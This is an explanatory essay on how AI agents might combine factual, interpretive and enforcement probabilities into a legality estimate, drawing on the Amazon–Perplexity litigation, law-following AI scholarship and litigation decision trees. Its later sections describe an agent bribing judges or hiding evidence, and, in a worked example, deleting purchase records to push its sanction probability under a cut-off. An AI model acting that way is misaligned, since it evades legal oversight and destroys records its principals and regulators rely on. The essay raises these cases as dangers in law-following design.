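# Combining factual, interpretive and enforcement probabilities into a single legality estimate

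## What a legality estimate is and the three doubts behind it

A legality estimate is a single number stating how likely it is that a contemplated action breaks the law. Despite the name, a higher number means the action is more likely to be illegal, so an action rated at 90% is probably unlawful. Lawyers routinely give clients rough estimates like this. Some legal scholars now want AI agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal for a user by browsing, buying or writing code with little supervision, to judge legality before they act. Such an agent may be unsure of the facts, of what the law says about those facts, and of whether anyone would act on a violation. Each of these doubts can have its own probability, but combining them into one figure takes care because the result can mean several different things.

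Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant to log in to her Amazon account and order a kettle. Amazon has told the company behind the assistant to keep its AI products out of the store. The assistant has seconds to decide whether to go ahead. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of an AI browser called Comet, over this kind of shopping. On March 9, 2026 a federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, and barred its agents from the site. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains that she relied on a 2016 appeals court ruling that lets a platform shut out a third party even when users have shared their passwords with it. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the order. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity's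 users were the ones who "accessed" the platform, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*), but Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reports that a district judge has let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. An agent assessing the kettle order in March would have had good reason to give a very different estimate from one assessing it in late August. Both courts were also ruling on how likely Amazon was to succeed, so their decisions were in a sense legality estimates too.

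### Two ways for an agent to judge legality

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) ask how an agent should decide whether an action it is considering is likely to violate the law. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should refuse illegal actions even when the person instructing them wants those actions done. Referring every legal question to a human lawyer, they write in a passage quoted in Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), would make agents dramatically less efficient and the whole proposal much less attractive. The agent therefore has to do at least some of the judging itself, and outsiders need some way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalization.

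One method is for the agent to reason from the legal materials to its own considered judgment about what they require. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this could lead an agent to radically unorthodox conclusions, and that a readiness to act on them might threaten the stability of the legal order. The agent might also conclude that the law gives no answer. Another difficulty, raised at the workshop, is that somebody has to decide how the agent interprets the law. A textualist keeps to the words of a statute, while a purposivist asks what it was meant to achieve. According to Lawfare, choosing between them is a design decision that developers would carry out automatically and at scale.

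Alternatively, the agent could predict how a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to an existing human authority, and because courts resolve disputes even when the law is controversial or indeterminate. But they see practical limits, since many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court in a form that judges can decide, which leaves the agent little to predict.

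O'Keefe and colleagues also ask what the agent may assume about its own influence on the case. A capable agent might foresee that it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon. Any of these could change the outcome without making the conduct lawful. They take the "Erie guess" as their model. When a federal court has to apply state law and the state's decisions are inconclusive, it estimates how the state's highest court would rule. It would clearly be improper for the federal court to base that estimate on the swing justice taking bribes. O'Keefe and colleagues want the same constraint on an agent's predictions.

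Even an honest prediction needs to specify which court will decide and when, as the Amazon case shows. It also needs good data, but Lawfare cites scholarship showing that judicial opinions often deliberately omit some of the reasoning behind them.

In practice the two methods probably overlap a good deal. An honest court decides largely by weighing legal arguments, so an agent that wants to predict the court has to weigh them too. The methods differ when the agent thinks the courts are wrong or when no court will ever hear the question.

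With either method, the agent usually gets a probability and still needs a cut-off above which it refuses. For at least some laws, O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that agents should refuse every action they predict may be unlawful. It is often hard to predict how a law will apply, and they think legal systems need some disobedience to evolve. They also think it is far more important for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking, which is a reason to set a lower cut-off for murder but not to raise the estimate itself.

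### The three doubts

The factual probability is the probability that the facts a rule depends on are present. For example, a driver who knows the parking rule but can't remember whether she paid for one hour or two is unsure only about what happened.

The facts that mattered in the Amazon case were technical. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Comet runs on the user's computer. Its assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and the Ninth Circuit's decision depended on that fact. An agent that did not know how its software routed requests would have had a factual doubt about the kettle.

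The interpretive probability is the probability that the law, applied to those facts, forbids the action. If a sign bans "vehicles" from a footpath, a man on an electric scooter may wonder whether he is riding one, and more information about the scooter won't help him much. Similarly, someone could know every detail of Comet's design and still be unsure whether Perplexity is "accessing" a computer. The Supreme Court reads that word in this context as entering a computer system or part of it.

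Interpretive doubt also covers which law applies. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that an agent must determine the jurisdiction before it can apply any rule, and that the jurisdiction may depend on where affected third parties are and the kind of action involved.

The enforcement probability is the probability that someone detects a violation and acts on it. A driver doing 75 where the limit is 70 knows her speed and the rule, but not whether the police will stop her. The enforcer can also be a private company, as in the Amazon case. Detection was part of that dispute because Perplexity had chosen not to send the identifying text (a "user-agent string") that would have let Amazon recognize an AI agent and block it.

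In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) says detection and enforcement are partial today because humans and their organizations have limited reasoning and administrative capacity. He thinks AI agents working as enforcers could one day catch even minor infractions. If he is right, enforcement probabilities based on past records may be much too low for future conduct.

### Four things one number could express

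A delivery company uses an agent to plan where its vans stop, and one loading bay has a confusing sign. The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 stops in the bay, 300 break the rule. If a tribunal heard all 1,000 cases, it would find a violation in 280, because some violations are hard to prove and tribunals make mistakes. Wardens issue fines for 30 of the 300 unlawful stops and for none of the lawful ones. Each fine is £80.

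| What the number expresses | Value for a stop in the bay |
|---|---|
| The stop is unlawful (the violation probability) | 30% |
| A tribunal would find it unlawful if it heard the case | 28% |
| The stop is unlawful and wardens catch and fine it (the sanction probability) | 3% |
| The expected cost of the sanction | £2.40 |

All four figures describe the same van in the same bay. If a manager asks whether stopping there is legal and the agent replies "3% risk", she will believe something false, even though 3% is the correct probability of a sanction. The expected cost is an amount of money, not a probability, and it can be the same for a probably lawful action and a doubtful one. A 1% chance of a £10,000 fine and a 50% chance of a £200 fine both have an expected cost of £100.

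O'Keefe and colleagues ask about the violation probability, but their method tries to predict what a court would find. They also cite Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a person suffer for what he does. Holmes's view suggests estimating the sanction probability, though people disagree about whether enforcement belongs in the estimate at all.

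"Unlawful" also needs a definition. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, observes that the law imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so telling an agent to follow the law is currently a bit like telling a cow to follow it. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view under the CFAA, calling Perplexity's agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?*, 2026).

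Kolt's practical way round this is to ask whether the agent's conduct would be a civil or criminal wrong if a human did it. One could also ask whether the user or the developer breaks the law. The answers to these questions can differ from each other and from one law to another. The Ninth Circuit's ruling covered the CFAA and its Californian counterpart but, as Mondaq notes, left room for Amazon to bring contract and tort claims. So the target should be something like "the probability that Perplexity violates the CFAA by placing this order", because "the probability that this is illegal" leaves too much open.

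### When the law has no settled answer

The interpretive probability is the hardest of the three to make sense of, because the legal question may have no answer. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish law that is hard to discern from law that is indeterminate. When the law is hard to discern, an answer exists but the agent hasn't found it. A 40% probability that the law forbids an action then reflects the agent's uncertainty about something fixed, like a 40% chance that a half-remembered phone number ends in seven. When the law is indeterminate, it doesn't yet forbid or permit the action, so "the probability that the law forbids it" has no obvious value.

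A workable fix is to define the number as the probability that a court with authority over the question would forbid the action, if the question came before it and nobody cheated. Courts have to rule even where existing law doesn't settle the question, so this event has a yes-or-no outcome. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this approach, writing that prediction may be the wrong theory of what law is, but that people may still be justified in using it when they have to act under legal uncertainty.

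The Amazon appeal shows how the repair helps. One of the judges, Eric Tung, suggested at the hearing that the user might be handing Perplexity a key that it then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy", he said, according to a wire report on Stockopedia. His colleague John Hinderaker said the 1986 statute was "not really built" to consider AI. Some lawyers will think the statute had one right reading all along, and others will think the judges had to choose one. Before the ruling, a lawyer from either camp could have said "40%" and meant the chance that the panel would side with Amazon. However, the number is of little use for a rule that no court will ever apply.

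It would be a mistake to instead use the share of lawyers who think an action is illegal. If a hundred lawyers each put the chance of an adverse ruling at 60%, all hundred will call the action probably illegal, but the probability is still 60%.

### Conditional probability, calibration and the Brier score

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has occurred. To calculate it from records, one counts only the cases where the assumption holds. In the loading bay, wardens fine 30 of the 300 unlawful stops, so the enforcement probability, which is the probability of a fine given a violation, is 30/300, or 10%. The sanction probability is the share of all 1,000 stops that are fined, which is 3%. It equals the probability of a violation (30%) multiplied by the enforcement probability (10%). Reversing the order of the events changes the result, since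 the probability of a violation given a fine is 30/30, or 100%. The interpretive probability is also conditional. It takes the facts as given, so an agent should not lower it merely because it doubts the facts.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent gives a hundred different actions a 70% chance of being unlawful and about 70 of them turn out to be, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 40 do, it overstates the danger. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that an agent should reflect on legal issues and decide whether an action is lawful before taking it. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agentic AI and legal frameworks, objects that a language model does not weigh legal risk as a human judge does but statistically predicts the next piece of text. That may well be true, but calibration does not depend on how the agent arrived at its numbers,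 so checking them against outcomes would still settle whether they are any good.

An agent that gives an estimate of 30% for every one of the 1,000 stops is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well the forecasts separate lawful stops from unlawful ones. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower is better. An 80% forecast that an action is unlawful scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the action proves unlawful and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it proves lawful.

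The agent that always says 30% scores 0.21 on average. A second agent gives 60% to 400 of the stops, of which 240 are unlawful, and 10% to the other 600, of which 60 are unlawful. It is just as well calibrated as the first agent, but it scores 0.15.

To compute either measure, someone has to find out afterwards which actions were unlawful. This is harder than checking a weather forecast, because most actions never come before a court, and the ones that do are unlikely to be typical. Fines are much simpler to count than violations, so the sanction probability is far easier to score than the violation probability. In the loading bay example, an evaluator who looked only at fines would record 270 unlawful stops as lawful, and an agent that had correctly put the probability of a violation at 30% would appear to have overstated it tenfold.

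## Multiplying the probabilities, step by step

A chemical distributor asks its AI agent to send some old drums to a reuse broker, who finds buyers for surplus materials. A waste rule forbids sending hazardous waste to anyone without a permit, and the broker has none. (The rule and figures are invented.) The labels on the drums have faded, so the agent uses purchase records to estimate a 0.6 probability that they contain a hazardous solvent. If they do, it estimates a 0.5 probability that the rule covers them, because lawyers disagree about whether something sent away for reuse is "waste". If the transfer does break the rule, the agent estimates a 0.1 probability that an inspector will find out and act.

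Let F be the event that the drums contain the solvent, L the event that the law forbids the transfer, and E the event that an inspector acts. The formula for joining them follows from the standard definition of conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives as the probability of both events divided by the probability of the one assumed:

P(L given F) = P(F and L) ÷ P(F)

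Multiplying both sides by P(F) gives

P(F and L) = P(F) × P(L given F)

"F and L" is itself an event, so the same step works again with E:

P(F and L and E) = P(F) × P(L given F) × P(E given F and L)

This is the chain rule. For the drums, the violation probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the sanction probability is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03. The same numbers give the probability of every way the transfer could turn out:

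| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No hazardous solvent, so the transfer is lawful | 1 − 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Solvent, but the rule doesn't cover the transfer | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 |
| The transfer breaks the rule and nobody acts | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The transfer breaks the rule and an inspector acts | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.03 |

As with the loading bay, reporting only the 3% would hide the 30% chance of breaking the law, and knowing that figure might persuade the warehouse manager to have one of the drums tested first. She couldn't work out the 30% from the 3%. A 3% chance of a sanction could mean that the transfer certainly breaks the rule and inspectors act on 3% of violations, or that it has only a 3% chance of breaking the rule but would certainly be punished if it did. The agent should therefore give her the 30%, whether or not it also gives the 3%.

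### What each figure assumes

The full chain rule holds even if the three events are related, but each later probability must be estimated on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. People often remember a shorter version, P(F) × P(L) × P(E), which is right only if the events are independent, meaning that learning about some of them leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged.

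Aaron and Brazil (2015), in *Shaking Decision Trees for Risks and Rewards*, an article for lawyers and mediators, use two jars of marbles to show why the second probability should assume that the first step has succeeded. A player wins by drawing a red marble from each jar. The first jar is 80% red and the second is 50% red, so the chance of winning is 40%. If drawing red from the first jar changes the second to 70% red, the chance of winning rises to 56%. Multiplying by 50% would then be wrong, because the second jar is 70% red for every player who can still win.

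The agent should therefore estimate the probability that the transfer is unlawful assuming a laboratory has found solvent in the drums, and the probability of enforcement assuming the transfer is unlawful. The second estimate is easy to get wrong when using official records. Suppose inspectors act on 3 out of every 100 transfers to brokers like this one, counting both lawful and unlawful transfers. An agent that uses 0.03 as its enforcement probability will calculate 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009, which is less than a third of the right answer. The 0.03 is already the probability of a sanction, because the records include all transfers rather than only violations.

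The contents of the drums vary from one shipment to the next, but the legal question has the same answer every time, so a 30% chance of illegality doesn't mean that about 300 of 1,000 such shipments would break the rule. If the agent sends 1,000 shipments and about 600 contain solvent, it will break the law either about 600 times or not at all, with a 50% chance of each. The average is still 300, but an agent that repeatedly relies on one doubtful reading can't expect its legal mistakes to even out.

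### Several possible facts

In the simple version the drums either contain hazardous solvent or they don't. Suppose the purchase records actually point to three possibilities. There is a 0.3 chance that the drums hold used solvent, a 0.3 chance that they hold solvent nobody has ever opened, and a 0.4 chance that they hold something harmless. Used solvent looks much more like waste, so the agent puts the probability that the rule covers the transfer at 0.8 for used solvent, 0.2 for unopened solvent and 0 for harmless contents. It then multiplies within each possibility and adds the results:

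0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the law of total probability. The possibilities must exclude one another and cover everything that could be in the drums. If some drums might hold used solvent and others unopened solvent, that combination is a separate possibility and needs its own line.

The total is the same as before because the earlier 0.5 was the average of 0.8 and 0.2. But the agent can now see that having someone open a drum would change the estimate to 80%, 20% or zero, so it could learn more from a quick look than from another hour of legal research.

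The agent would be wrong to apply the law only to the most likely version of the facts. The most likely of the three possibilities is that the contents are harmless, so the agent would report a violation probability of zero when the correct figure is 30%.

Enforcement can also vary with the facts. Suppose inspectors act on 12% of violations involving used solvent and 2% of those involving unopened solvent. The sanction probability is then 0.24 × 0.12 + 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.03, as before. The simple average of the two rates, 7%, would give 0.021, which is too low because four out of five violations involve used solvent.

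### Exceptions and defenses

Now suppose the rule exempts small quantities. The agent gives the exemption a 0.25 chance of applying, assuming that the drums contain solvent and the rule would otherwise cover them. The transfer is unlawful only if the exemption doesn't apply, so the new factor is 1 − 0.25, and the violation probability falls to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.225. A further exemption, with a 0.2 chance of applying when the small-quantity one doesn't, would lower it to 0.18. Alternatively, the agent could account for every exemption when it first estimates whether the law forbids the transfer, but then it shouldn't multiply by the exemption factors again.

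Some defenses prevent punishment without making the conduct lawful, so they belong in the enforcement probability. For example, an illegal transfer is still illegal after the deadline for prosecution has passed.

In *Expected Value of a Lawsuit*, a guide for law students, Pandya (2025) works through a case with two defenses. A smoker with stomach cancer blames a chemical that a company used. The company has a 1-in-3 chance of persuading the jury that the smoker was never exposed to it. If that fails, the company has a 1-in-4 chance of persuading the jury that the exposure didn't cause his cancer. The smoker therefore gets past both defenses with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

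Pandya also allows for a 10% chance that the jurors, having heard about conditions at the plant, will ignore the defenses and find the company liable. That raises the chance of a liability verdict to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. This possibility should count towards a forecast of the verdict but not towards the violation probability, because a jury that ignores a good defense doesn't make the company's conduct unlawful.

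### Several rules

The drums must also travel with the right transport papers, and the agent estimates a 0.2 chance that the shipment breaks this rule. If this is independent of whether it breaks the waste rule, the chance that it breaks neither is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44. Adding 0.3 and 0.2 would give 0.5, which is too high because it double-counts the 6% of cases where the shipment breaks both rules.

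Adding a required element to a rule lowers the probability of a violation or leaves it unchanged, because one more thing has to be true before the conduct is unlawful. Adding another applicable rule raises the probability or leaves it unchanged, because it creates another way to break the law. People tend to underestimate both effects. JAMS's *What Is Your Case Really Worth?*, an article from a mediation provider, describes a trial team that faces five hurdles, gives itself a 75% chance at each, and calls its overall chances excellent, although its chance of clearing all five is 24%. An action with only a 5% chance of breaking each of ten independent rules has a 40% chance of breaking at least one.

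Senger, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, makes the same point in *Decision Analysis in Negotiation* using the Nebraska Cornhuskers football team. He cites a statistician's estimates for the team's 13 regular-season games in 2002. The Cornhuskers were favored in every game, with chances of winning that ranged from 57% to 99%. Their chance of winning all 13 was only 11%, and they ended up losing several. Similarly, an agent that has to comply with a dozen rules may be unlikely to comply with all of them, even if it is likely to comply with each one.

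Real disputes often combine the two structures. Victor (2015), in *Decision Tree Analysis*, describes plaintiffs who can win on either a contract claim or a tort claim, each of which has two or more elements. If each claim has two elements and every element has a 0.7 chance, either claim alone succeeds with probability 0.49, but at least one of them succeeds with probability 0.74. (This treats all four elements as independent, and Victor warns that they may influence one another.)

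A combined figure also doesn't show how serious each violation would be. The 0.44 for the drums covers everything from a missing form to the illegal transfer of a hazardous chemical. If the agent has a lower cut-off for serious offenses, it needs the separate figures too.

### Ranges

The agent's 0.30 looks more exact than it is. Suppose the agent would accept anything from 0.4 to 0.8 for the solvent and from 0.3 to 0.7 for the law. Multiplying the two low ends gives 0.12 and multiplying the two high ends gives 0.56, so the violation probability could be anywhere from 12% to 56%. Multiplication widens the relative uncertainty quickly, since the top of the solvent range is twice the bottom, but the top of the combined range is almost five times the bottom. Multiplying by an enforcement probability of 0.05 to 0.2 gives a sanction probability of 0.6% to 11.2%, where the top is about 19 times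 the bottom.

An exemption makes a violation less likely, so the lower bound on the violation probability uses the exemption's highest probability, and the upper bound uses its lowest. If the small-quantity exemption has a 0.1 to 0.4 chance of applying, the violation probability ranges from 0.12 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.072 to 0.56 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.504.

The agent's best estimate is still 0.30, although the middle of the range from 0.12 to 0.56 is 0.34. The extremes are less likely than values nearer the middle, unless whatever makes one factor low also makes the other low. The true probability could also fall outside the range. If the agent is 90% sure of each starting range and its errors are unrelated, there is a 19% chance that at least one factor's true value lies outside its starting range.

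Pandya has a good test of whether a range matters. He asks lawyers for the lowest plausible, highest plausible and most likely value of each probability, then has them try values in between to see whether their advice changes. In one of his examples, a plaintiff has a $40,000 settlement offer. A trial would cost her $20,000, win or lose, and she would receive $100,000 if she won. If her chance of winning is 55%, the trial is worth $35,000 to her, so she should settle. But her chance could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%, and the trial becomes the better choice above 60%, so finding out more before she accepts is well worth it.

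The same method applies to the drums. If the manager refuses anything with more than a 20% chance of being illegal, the range of 12% to 56% falls on both sides of her cut-off, so her decision depends on doubts she may be able to reduce. A test that found solvent would change the range to 30–70%, entirely above her cut-off, and one that found none would bring the estimate to zero. If her cut-off were 5% or 70%, her decision would be the same anywhere in the original range.

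A range also helps when the same number can rest on very different evidence. An agent might say 0.5 because the courts have split evenly, or because it couldn't find any cases. But if the agent has to act immediately and can't learn anything more, it needs a single figure to compare with the cut-off. Calculating a Brier score also requires a single figure.

### How lawyers do it

Lawyers have a version of this method called the litigation decision tree. Each uncertain event in a lawsuit is a fork with a probability on every branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end. Heavin and Keet write in *A Spectrum of Tools to Support Litigation Risk Assessment* that legal academics and practitioners have recommended decision trees since the 1980s, but that litigators still don't commonly use them.

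One of Victor's trees is quite close to the drum example because it multiplies probabilities about facts by a probability about law. A manufacturer sues a supplier over a faulty component that it says delayed a new product. Victor estimates a 60% chance that the manufacturer will persuade the jury that the component fell short of the contract, a 25% chance that the judge will read the contract as allowing damages for delay, and, if the judge does, an 80% chance that the jury will find that the component caused at least some of the delay.

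The manufacturer's chance of winning delay damages is therefore 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 12%. It has a 48% chance of recovering only the $4 million cost of replacing the component, and a 40% chance of getting nothing. On Victor's figures, an award that includes delay damages would average $14 million, so the claim is worth $3.6 million before legal costs. Victor says lawyers who try to value the case in their heads, using the same probabilities, may well arrive at anything from $2 million to $8 million. If he is right, much of their disagreement comes from the arithmetic rather than their views of the case.

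Victor usually puts the issues in the order in which the judge and jury are likely to decide them, because the wrong order can have a major effect on lawyers' estimates. The chain rule gives the same answer in any order, provided each probability assumes the events already counted, but some orders are much easier to think about. For example, a lawyer can answer "Does the rule cover used solvent?" more easily than the strange question "If the rule covers these drums, what is in them?"

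To fill in a tree, Victor has lawyers identify every uncertainty that could affect the result, write down the reasons each might go either way, and only then assign probabilities. Reeves suggests asking how many times out of ten a given result would occur. LexBlog's *Misuse of Probability in Decision Tree Analysis* (2021) recommends that several lawyers who know the case do this together and consider the evidence against their side first, to counter their tendency to look for support for it.

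Heavin and Keet describe a method by the mediator Michael Palmer, in which a lawyer gives low, medium and high estimates for each element of a claim. For example, she might give 90%, 92% and 97% for the chance of proving that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Palmer averages these to get 93%, then multiplies the averages for all the elements. Giving three estimates makes the lawyer think about her uncertainty, but averaging them removes that uncertainty from the final number.

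The probabilities also need evidence to support them. LexBlog recounts a 1986 case about a three-year-old who put her hand in a meat tenderizer at a grocery store. An engineering professor had multiplied his probabilities for six events, such as the child wandering off and someone leaving the machine running, and told the jury that the accident was a one-in-a-billion event. The appeals court objected that he had no studies to support any of his figures and that he had multiplied them as if the events were independent.

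Lawyers can misuse the method in negotiations too. In LexBlog's example, a defendant claims a 50% chance of getting the case dismissed early and, failing that, a 50% chance of winning without a trial. This seems to leave the plaintiff only a 25% chance of reaching trial. The plaintiff replies that an appeals court has a 50% chance of reversing either ruling, which cuts the defendant's chance of avoiding trial from 75% to 37.5%. Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but neither gives a reason for its 50% figures.

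A long list of steps can push an agent's estimate down even when the agent has learned nothing new. Splitting a step shouldn't change the product. Suppose the chance that the drums contain solvent is 0.6, and that any drums that aren't full are empty. The agent could split this into a 0.75 chance that the drums are full and a 0.8 chance that full drums contain solvent, and the product would still be 0.6. But if it gave each part a cautious-sounding 0.7, the product would fall to 0.49. Aaron and Brazil warn that very complex decision trees can distort reality in this way, though they think an overly simple tree can miss real ways to lose.

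To check a finished tree, Aaron and Brazil suggest varying the important estimates. For example, a lawyer who put the chance of liability at 65% would also try 55%, 60%, 70% and 75%. Senger recommends writing down an intuitive estimate of the case's value before starting, and working out the reason if the calculated figure is very different. Aaron and Brazil would then re-examine both figures, because the lawyer may be unable to multiply five probabilities in his head and the tree may have left something out. An agent could do much the same by first estimating a single probability for the whole question, then comparing it with the product.

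Lawyers also revise a tree as the case goes on. In Senger's example of a discrimination claim, the plaintiff has a 75% chance of surviving an attempt to end the case before trial, a 90% chance of making a basic showing of discrimination and a 67% chance of proving that the employer's explanation was a pretext. The claim is worth $55,853 at the start, $74,471 once the plaintiff clears the first stage and $123,500 after the last stage, when only the size of the award is still uncertain.

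An agent can't copy a litigation tree unchanged. Practitioners use these trees to predict verdicts and payments, so they include forks for procedural rulings and jury sympathy, which don't belong in a violation probability. They also offer little evidence that trees make forecasts more accurate. Senger writes that intuition is no more accurate than decision analysis and may be less accurate, but he reports no test of this.

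## Whether the chance of enforcement belongs in the estimate

The figure for the drums fell from 0.30 to 0.03 when it included the chance that an inspector acts. People who argue over whether to include that chance can accept both numbers but disagree about which one an agent should use when deciding whether to go ahead.

### The case for including enforcement

In his 1897 essay *The Path of the Law*, Holmes writes that people pay for legal advice because courts can call on the whole power of the state, and clients want to know when they risk facing it. Lawyers therefore sell predictions. Holmes recommends looking at the law as a "bad man" would, someone who cares nothing for morality but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same size.

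Taken at face value, this argument supports a sanction probability. If C is the event that the conduct ends up in court and J is the event that the court makes the person pay or suffer for it, the bad man wants to know

P(C and J) = P(C) × P(J given C)

Much of the essay fits a narrower prediction, P(J given C), which leaves out the chance of getting caught. Holmes's lawyer makes predictions from law reports, treatises and statutes, which show how courts treat the people brought before them but very little about how many offenders never get there. Holmes also says a lawyer can ignore that a client wore a white hat when he made a contract, because the courts will act the same way whatever he wore. A bad man would care if a hat stopped witnesses from recognizing him, but Holmes doesn't discuss that case.

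Holmes does treat enforcement as relevant in one passage. He recalls hearing a professor say that a German population would revolt if a glass of beer cost two cents more. A statute that raised the price, Holmes writes, would be "empty words" because nobody could enforce it. But a law that the state can't enforce against anyone is an extreme case, and it doesn't show that a law is weaker wherever offenders have a good chance of escaping.

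Luban argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (1997) that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish. Holmes asks his audience to be indifferent to "other and greater things" only for the moment, so that they can study law separately from morals. He is describing a way to understand the law, so it would be odd to treat the bad man as a model for how an agent should behave.

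Economists have a more direct reason to include enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 article, takes what its subtitle calls an economic approach to crime. In the notation set out in Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, p is the probability of apprehension and f is the monetary value of the cost an offender then pays. The expected sanction for one offense is

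p × f

Here p is conditional on the person having committed an offense. Someone who isn't sure they have must also multiply by the violation probability. If the fine for an illegal transfer is $50,000, the expected sanction for sending the drums is 0.30 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $1,500.

Becker uses the formula to ask how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how heavily it should punish them. Both crime and fighting it are costly, so for Becker there is an optimal amount of crime, the amount that minimizes society's total loss, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

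Probably the strongest argument for including the chance of enforcement is that lawmakers can set a larger fine to make up for the violations inspectors miss. For example, if an illegal transfer does $5,000 of harm and inspectors catch one in ten, a fine of $50,000 makes the expected sanction equal to the harm. An agent that assumed certain punishment would weigh the full $50,000 against the benefits of a transfer, which would make it overcautious by a factor of ten. So if an agent counts the size of a penalty, it also needs to count the chance of receiving it.

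Becker's formula takes the law as known. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, study a company that doesn't know where a court will draw the line. They take up the subject again in a journal article, Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. One of the working paper's examples is a railroad whose sparks can set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad chooses a level of risk, x. Its benefit from that level is B(x), and the expected harm to other people is L(x). A court will later decide how much risk was acceptable, and F(x) is the probability that it sets the limit below x. If a railroad that goes over the limit has to pay for all the harm, its expected gain is

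B(x) − F(x)L(x)

In the basic model, F(x) reflects only doubt about the legal standard. Calfee and Craswell point out that, read broadly, it can also depend on the level of public enforcement, the cost of bringing a suit and the rules of evidence. The source of the doubt doesn't matter to a railroad that cares only about money. A 50% chance that its conduct is unlawful, with certain enforcement, costs it the same as certainly unlawful conduct with a 50% chance of enforcement.

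In the model, the chance of liability can also change with the conduct itself. In an invented example, a railroad's trains do $50,000 of damage a year, and it has a 50% chance of being liable, so it expects to pay $25,000. Another train would earn it $10,000 and do $10,000 of extra damage. If the extra train raises the chance of liability to 55%, the expected payment rises by $8,000 to 0.55 × $60,000 = $33,000, so the railroad runs the train. If the extra train raises the chance to 70%, the expected payment rises by $17,000 to $42,000, so the railroad does not run it.

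Uncertainty can therefore make a company take more risk than is best for society, because it might escape liability for the damage, or less, because a little more caution greatly improves its chance of paying nothing. Calfee and Craswell conclude that the traditional advice to multiply a penalty by one over the probability of punishment works only in special cases. With full damages, the right multiplier is always smaller than that, and can be less than one. An agent calculating an expected sanction should estimate the chance of enforcement separately for each version of an action, because inspectors are more likely to pursue a flagrant violation than a marginal one.

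A regulator still needs to know which kind of doubt protects the railroad, because hiring inspectors won't settle what "reasonable" means. *Probabilistic Compliance* offers an alternative to deterrence theory. The article analyzes legal uncertainty first, then considers uncertainty about detection as well. It finds that people tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain, which gives regulators a reason to clarify it.

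The economic formulas are sound for predicting what people will do or what a penalty will cost them, but they give no reason to call the result the probability that an action is illegal. A manager who budgets for fines needs the $1,500 figure, and she can use it while keeping the 30% as a separate estimate.

### The case for leaving it out

In 2022 O'Keefe proposed that an agent should judge what he called "idealized legality" by asking how a legal dispute over its action would end if everyone knew all the relevant facts. The agent would ignore procedural obstacles and any advantage one side had in legal resources. If one side could use a persuasive AI system in court, the agent would assume that the other side had it too. Under this test, sending the drums at night is as unlawful as sending them past the inspectors' office.

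The factual probability still applies under this idealization, because the imaginary court knows what is in the drums but the agent can only put the chance of solvent at 0.6. The test therefore gives the violation probability, P(F) × P(L given F), which is 0.30 for the drums.

The main reason to leave out enforcement is that an agent can change it. O'Keefe warned that a sufficiently smart agent could reduce its expected liability by hiding its actions, knowledge or intentions, or by corrupting the proceedings. Suppose the manager tells her agent to keep the sanction probability below 2%. The sanction probability for the drums is 3%, so the agent should refuse. But if it deletes the purchase records, an inspector may have only a 0.05 chance of acting on a violation, and the sanction probability falls to 1.5%. The agent then goes ahead, and it has probably broken a second law by deleting the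 records. The deletion doesn't change the violation probability, because the contents of the drums are the same.

The arithmetic causes trouble even if the agent never hides anything. An agent with a cut-off of 2% on the sanction probability refuses when

P(V) × P(E given V) > 0.02

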